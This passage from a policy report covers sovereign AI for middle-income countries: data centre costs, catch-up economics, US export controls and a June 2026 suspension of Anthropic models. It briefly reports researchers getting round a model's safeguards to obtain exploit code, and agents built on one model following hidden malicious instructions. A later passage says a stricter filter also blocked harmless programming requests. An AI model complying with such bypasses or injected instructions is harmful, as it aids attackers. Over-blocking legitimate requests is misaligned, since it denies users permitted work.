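| Opening one year late | About $550 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Higher cooling costs in a hot climate | $60 million |

Opening late is so expensive because it delays revenue, which can reach nearly $200 million a month for a 100 MW centre. India, the only middle-income country among the ten, ranks behind the United States because projects take longer, even though construction and labour cost much less there. If India could open data centres as quickly as the United Arab Emirates, it would overtake the United States, Canada and Finland. In Mumbai, the company Colt took six years from buying land to opening a 100 MW centre. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its Texas site running in 13 months.

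The two models give consistent results for hardware and electricity but different main obstacles, because they describe different investors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a company that pays from its own cash, so high local interest rates don't affect it, and that already has its customers' trust. Lokshin includes producers who have to borrow locally and start with no foreign customers. A government that wants Microsoft to build should therefore speed up permits and grid connections. If it wants a domestic company to export computing, it has to bring down borrowing costs and convince foreigners that their data will be safe, which takes much longer.

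Delay can be even worse for a state-owned project. Companies normally take delivery of chips at the end of construction, so a late building ties up little of their money. A government that buys chips early, perhaps to spend its budget before the year ends, would lose a quarter of their four-year working life if power arrived a year late.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that demand affects a data centre's value more than location does. A 5% rise in revenue increases that value by about 8.5%, while moving the data centre from the United States to the United Arab Emirates increases it by 3.5%. They advise governments to hesitate before subsidising an industry that already has plenty of money.

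### Applying the catch-up formula

To apply the earlier catch-up formula to AI, we replace the world price with the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing this requires about every eight months, so the cost falls by about 65% a year even without cheaper chips, compared with the 10% or 20% used in the worked example.

With the same starting gap and rate of learning as in that example, a developer would have to double its cumulative output 4.7 times a year, a 25-fold increase, to gain on a price that falls 65% a year. No programme could sustain that, so a country that relied only on its own experience would never catch up.

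Latecomers also get some of the leaders' progress free, through published methods and downloadable models. If f is the share of that progress they get free, ln(1 − d) in the formula becomes (1 − f) × ln(1 − d). The figures in the table are for a developer that doubles its output every year.

| Share of the leaders' progress that reaches the developer free | Years to match the leaders' cost |
|---|---|
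| All | 3.1 |
| 90% | 5.8 |
| 80% | About 46 |
| 75% | Never |

Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies between tasks. But the table shows how much a latecomer's prospects depend on what the leaders publish. If leading developers released somewhat less, a programme on course to succeed in six years could become hopeless, however well officials ran it.

The formula also leaves out the rising cost of entry. If a frontier training run costs $500 million now and the cost keeps growing 3.5 times a year, a single run will exceed the country's $2 billion budget in little more than a year, and will cost about $21 billion, or 1% of its GDP, in three years. The cost of training a model as good as today's best would fall to about $22 million over the same period. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth at the frontier may be slowing because power, money and data are running short, but even much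 slower growth would outpace any government's budget. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. That is enough for tutoring or translation, but much less reassuring in cybersecurity, where defenders may face attackers who use the newest models.

### How AI differs from aircraft and chips

Rising entry costs make AI harder for a latecomer to enter than older industries were. Taiwan's first chip project needed about $10 million, and Embraer started with $1 million. Products in those industries also lasted longer. South Korea's telephone company was still using its home-grown exchanges 17 years after they entered service, so one research investment covered many years of use. A national language model can fall behind in months, and its owner must then pay for another.

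Imported hardware is another difficulty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that without advanced chips, no national strategy, training scheme or regulatory change can make it possible to train large models. This is true of frontier-scale training but too pessimistic about adapting existing models, which needs so few chips that a team can rent them. Embraer also relied on imports, but its customers paid for each engine when they bought the plane. A government has to buy a whole data centre of chips before it has any users, and replace them every few years. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a cluster's cost, so the example country would need about $1.4 billion a year in foreign currency. India's first chip company waited years for equipment when the country ran short of dollars in 1991.

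Downloadable models make AI easier to enter than aircraft or chips. A new aircraft maker could license a design, but it still had to build a factory and win a safety certificate before it could sell anything. An AI team can start with a finished model and test a product on users within weeks. Failed projects also cost little. The team that trained Agaram, the Tamil model, spent less than about $15,000 on the whole project, while the government's data centre would cost $2 billion a year. Officials can therefore support hundreds of small teams and drop the ones whose products nobody uses.

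### Can governments afford it?

Upper-middle-income countries spend 4.2% of GDP on business subsidies, according to Fernandes and Reed. In the example country that would be $84 billion a year. Its government could fund the $2 billion AI budget without new taxes or borrowing by cutting other subsidies by 2.4%. But many of those subsidies are tax breaks, and the companies that benefit will fight to keep them.

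Some analysts doubt that governments have money to spare for AI. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points to high public debt across much of the developing world and recommends that governments instead make it easier for businesses to adopt AI. *AI’s Political Impact* also warns that sovereign AI is expensive and doesn't always work.

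Debt matters mainly because it raises the return a programme has to earn. Suppose the government of a $2 trillion economy spends 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years, and the benefits begin in the eleventh year and last indefinitely. To pass Bastable's test at 5% interest, the programme must permanently raise GDP by 0.06%, or about $1.3 billion a year. At 10% interest, it must raise GDP by 0.16%, or $3.2 billion a year. Neither gain is impossible, but a cluster that mostly stands idle would fall far short. The calculation also assumes that spending stops after ten years, but a country that wants to keep running its own models must go on replacing chips.

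The Center for Global Development also complains that governments often measure the full cost of AI policies poorly, which is harder to answer. Budgets show grants but seldom the revenue lost through tax holidays or the cost of selling electricity at a discount. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so every cent of discount per kilowatt-hour costs the state or its power company about $88 million a year. By Carnegie's estimates, a one-cent discount would add only about 0.6% to the data centre's value, less than the investor would gain by opening two months earlier.

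## Cut-offs of access and export controls: how dependence has worked, and the strategies proposed

Domestic computing can cost up to a fifth more than computing in the cheapest country, and the main reason to pay the difference is the risk that a foreign government will cut off the supply. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. The consultant Paul Triolo called it the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

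### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to anyone, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got Mythos. Most middle-income countries therefore had no access to Mythos that could be cut off.

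On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

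A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use the models and required Anthropic to get a licence before serving any foreigner, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*.

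Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government published no evidence of its own in the letter. The dispute hardly matters to foreign customers, because the service stopped either way.

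The government restored access in stages, starting on 26 June, when it let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter, which also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Foreign organisations were still waiting for Mythos.

OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, met a milder restriction. At the government's request, OpenAI released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a way of vetting models before release, but they had not finished. In the meantime, OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this kind of process the long-term default. The administration cleared the model on 7 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026)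 reported, and OpenAI opened it to everyone two days later. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Treasury secretaries took part in the review. Foreign customers lost no existing access, but they waited 13 days for a model that approved customers were already using.

American customers also lost access to Claude Fable 5, which gave Anthropic domestic allies who wanted the order lifted. The next order may not have that effect, because once companies can identify users' nationality, a government can block foreign users without inconveniencing its own voters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider controls that do this.

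### What users switched to

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger's study of its traffic, gives weekly shares for June. The table combines the shares of Chinese developers other than Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

| Week in June | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | GLM | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent |
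|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable) | 19.1% | 13.9% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (release and order) | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

GLM seems to have gained mainly from its Chinese rivals, since Chinese developers together had about 67% of the traffic before the order and 66% at the end of the month. The blogger concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but OpenRouter was growing and Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week, nearly a quarter more than in the week before it released Fable. Z.ai also launched GLM-5.2 just after the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price, so it would be hard to attribute GLM's rise to the cut-off in any case.

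Developers had moved to Chinese models well before June because of price. According to Gordon, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. The saving on a finished task is smaller than the price per token implies, because some cheap models write much more. The blogger reports that GLM-5.2 used 42,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year to August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Chen and Soni report that Chinese models gained most in developing countries and in those with close ties to Beijing. They quote an analyst who expects developers to keep their old models and send part of their work to the new ones. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch easily, so banks and ministries would probably move more slowly.

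The uncertainty seems to have hurt Anthropic too. On 12 July the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody could be sure of keeping access to Fable, although that is one person's impression.

In India, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported no direct impact, though experts called the order a wake-up call. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported that others proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, about 22 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget. Losing a three-day-old model for 18 days is weak evidence for spending that much, because nobody had yet built much on Fable and older models were still available. Losing a service that thousands of offices have used for years is a stronger worry.

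### Longer and shorter cut-offs

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not joined the sanctions, but that did not protect Nayara, because Microsoft had to consider its obligations elsewhere.

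Two Chinese companies lost access for longer. In April 2018 the US government banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a telephone equipment maker that had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and resumed in July, after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine and put $400 million in escrow. In 2020 American rules stopped Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC. Huawei spent more than $20 billion a year on research over the next three years and returned in 2023 with a phone that used an advanced Chinese-made chip.

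A government needs different protection against each kind of cut-off. A copy of the data and a second supplier are enough for a cut-off of a few days or weeks. Stocks of equipment help for some months. A permanent ban calls for domestic capability on a scale that Huawei could pay for but few middle-income governments can. How likely each kind is remains a matter of judgement, because researchers have a handful of famous cases and no count of the far more numerous contracts that ran without interruption.

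### American rules on AI chips

Chip controls affect any government that wants its own data centre. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. It let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely and barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico and Kazakhstan, would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, although officials could allow more. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit. A programme spending $2 billion a year could buy about 54,000 chips, so it would have reached the limit in its first year, but the limit would hardly have affected a team adapting an existing model.

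The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open weights. The June 2026 order went further by stopping foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control.

The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Controls from 2023 still required a licence to export advanced chips to countries on certain American security lists, such as Kazakhstan, Egypt and Pakistan, and to companies with a Chinese parent company wherever they operated. India, Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia could buy the chips without a licence. Washington suspected that chips were reaching China through South-East Asia, and in July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit to re-export American AI chips.

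US policy towards China changed direction within a year. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, and that summer it allowed them again. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the much more powerful H200, and took a quarter of the proceeds. For other middle-income countries this meant more competition for the same chips. These reversals also show that the rules in force when a planner orders chips are a poor guide to whether the data centre will be able to get replacements four years later.

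### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States also wants countries to buy its technology. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Agencies such as the Export-Import Bank can help finance these packages, which addresses a real obstacle, the high cost of borrowing locally. But if a buyer takes the whole package, its suppliers at every layer are subject to the same government, and one order from Washington could stop them all.

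Pax Silica is a political declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 with rich allies including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. In February 2026 India became the first middle-income country to sign. Signatories may get investment and better treatment when they apply for chips, though it is too early to measure this. The June order on Fable and Mythos covered every foreigner, including those from signatory countries.

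### What each remedy protects against

Governments usually respond to the danger of a cut-off by building a data centre, commissioning a national model or downloading an open-weight one, but each of these measures protects only part of the system.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's data centre on home soil | Broken undersea cables, slow responses | Foreign orders to the operator |
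| State-owned data centre with imported chips | Loss of a foreign cloud service | Bans on replacement chips, parts and software |
| Second supplier from the same country | One company's failure or price rise | Orders from that country's government |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Withdrawal of the model | Lack of newer versions, hidden flaws, lack of chips to run it |
| Model trained at home | An end to foreign releases | Bans on chips, slow progress compared with the leaders |

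**Domestic data centres.** Anthropic sold Fable directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it had to re-enable access there after the order. An Indian bank using Fable from an American company's data centre in Mumbai would have lost access just as one using a server in Virginia would have. A state-owned centre avoids this, and its chips keep working after a ban. If the government had been replacing a quarter of them each year, it would still have three-quarters after one year and half after two. That would have been more than enough for a cut-off like ZTE's, but not for one like Huawei's.

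From 26 to 30 June, foreigners could use neither Fable nor GPT-5.6. A foreign company that had contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI was therefore protected against the failure of either firm, but not against an order from the US government. It could still use both companies' older models. To guard against an order that covered those too, it would have needed a supplier from another country or a model on its own machines.

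No government can revoke a downloaded model that sits on a ministry's own server, but the ministry needs enough chips to run it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need two. At the price in India's public pool, about $1.50 an hour for each chip, the two would cost about $210,000 a year. A ministry could keep a good model ready for emergencies for a tiny fraction of what a national data centre costs, though two servers would support only the ministry's most important services.

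Running a Chinese model locally keeps the data in the country, as some experts cited by Chen and Soni point out, but it does not change how the model behaves. CAISI reported in 2025 that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants buyers to choose American models, so a ministry should repeat such tests itself, which it can do because the weights are open.

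The release of new open models may depend less on American chips than it used to. Z.ai is on an American trade blacklist, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that the company purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, the American government has limited power to stop such releases. The Chinese government could still stop them, and so could the companies if they decided to charge for access.

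**A model trained at home.** Sarvam relied on Nvidia's chips, software and engineers, so a ban on chip exports would stop its next model too. A domestic model does protect a country if foreign developers stop releasing theirs, provided the engineers who built it are still there. Every remedy in the table also needs people who can move a service from one model to another and test whether it still works.

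### The rival strategies

The World Bank warns that AI sovereignty can become a development trap, and prefers that countries adapt existing models and spread their purchases among several suppliers. It worries that a government with little money and few capable officials will use both to duplicate what it could buy. Evidence from Brazil's computer reserve to the price of a frontier training run supports the concern about cost. The claim that suppliers will remain easy to replace is a judgement. Events in June 2026 support it for chatbots and programming tools, where customers could change models within a day, but much less for the strongest cybersecurity models, which most countries could not buy from any supplier.

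The British think tank Chatham House offers four routes to countries that can't build everything: specialise, align, share and hedge.

Specialising means becoming hard to replace at one layer. Taiwan did this with chip manufacturing, which took about two decades from the RCA licence. Malaysia packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, but it has limited bargaining power while customers can move to China, Taiwan or, increasingly, India. A specialised industry is worth having for its jobs and exports. The claim that it would also deter a foreign government from cutting off AI models is speculation, since no country has tried to use one this way.

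Aligning means joining one great power's camp. Kazakhstan's agreement to buy Nvidia chips shows what a government can hope to gain. But alignment did not protect Japanese and South Korean institutions from the June order, and they lost access to Mythos along with everyone else. An ally might expect to regain access sooner than others, though in June only American organisations regained it.

Sharing means pooling money, data or machines. Türkiye already does this with its share of a supercomputer in Spain. If every upper-middle-income country except China paid 0.1% of its GDP into a joint fund, the fund would have about $14 billion a year, enough to build a data centre about a quarter as powerful as SpaceX's Colossus 2. That would support a strong shared model, much larger than any member could train alone. But the members would have to agree on which languages to put first, who could use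 the machine and where to build it. A member that fell out with the host country could lose access, so the fund would replace one form of dependence with a milder one. Latam-GPT and SEA-LION have pooled text, but no group of middle-income countries has yet pooled money on this scale, so this account of how a joint fund would work is conjecture.

Hedging means buying from both China and the United States. OpenRouter's traffic shows that developers find this easy with models, but governments find it much harder with chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. The same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, and withdrew the remarks a day later. A country that depends on Nvidia for most of its data centres can't risk losing that supply for a few thousand chips from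 a rival, so hedging on chips may be possible only for countries with little American supply to lose.

### The case for building anyway

Some analysts, including some at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, argue that countries should build domestic capability even if foreign products are better and cheaper. The best historical support is South Korea's development of its own telephone exchange, which helped to lower the price of foreign ones. A domestic AI model could also lower foreign prices without being the best in the world, if it were good enough for customers to threaten to switch to it. However, open-weight models already give customers much of this bargaining power for free, and no foreign manufacturer offered South Korea an equivalent in the 1980s.

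Security alone is a weak reason for a large programme. Suppose that losing foreign AI for a year would cost a $2 trillion economy 0.5% of its output, or $10 billion, and that the chance of this in any year is 2%. The expected loss is $200 million a year. A programme costing $2 billion a year would be worth it as insurance only if the chance were at least 20% and the programme prevented the whole loss. Nobody knows the real chance or cost of a cut-off, but a government that justifies its programme on security grounds should be willing to state its estimates, because the result depends so heavily on them. If the programme is meant mainly to train engineers, the cost per engineer and the number who stay are better tests.

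### Spreading AI rather than inventing it

Most of these strategies concern who makes AI, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues is the wrong thing to compete over in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). AI is a general-purpose technology that many industries can use, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies raise productivity only after firms across the economy have reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely therefore gains most, even if others lead in inventing it or in the most glamorous industry.

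Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but its economy did not overtake that of the United States, contrary to what many Americans expected. Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computers in the United States and its much larger supply of software engineers. The policy that follows is to train many competent users and connect universities with firms, which is cheaper than backing a national champion.

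Three cases can't settle the matter, and they concern great powers that were already among the leaders of their time, so extending the argument to Indonesia or Brazil is a judgement. South Korea and Taiwan also grew rich partly by making advanced products, which they would not have done under a policy of adoption alone. Ding's argument has better support from a study of technologies of the past two centuries, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018). New technologies have been reaching poor countries increasingly quickly, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Comin and Mestieri estimate that these patterns explain about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

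AI seems to be following the same course. The small firms in the World Bank's survey were almost as likely as American ones to use chatbots, but used them mostly for simple tasks. Microsoft (2026), in *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, estimates that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the global South, and that the gap had widened slightly since the first half. Microsoft extrapolates from use of its own products, so the trend is more reliable than the levels. Larger firms are adopting AI fastest. Brazil's statistics office found that 42% of industrial companies with at least 100 employees used AI in 2024, up from 17% in 2022.

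None of these surveys measures whether using AI makes firms produce more. A firm that translates emails with a chatbot and one that has reorganised its factory around AI both count as users. Asking firms which tasks they had changed and what happened to their costs would show far more about whether a country was catching up.

Successful diffusion also raises the cost of losing access. If firms came to rely on AI so heavily that a year without it would cost 2% of GDP, a 5% chance of a cut-off would be enough to justify the $2 billion programme in the insurance example, down from 20%. Long before firms became that dependent, a government could keep an open-weight model on its own servers and practise switching to it.
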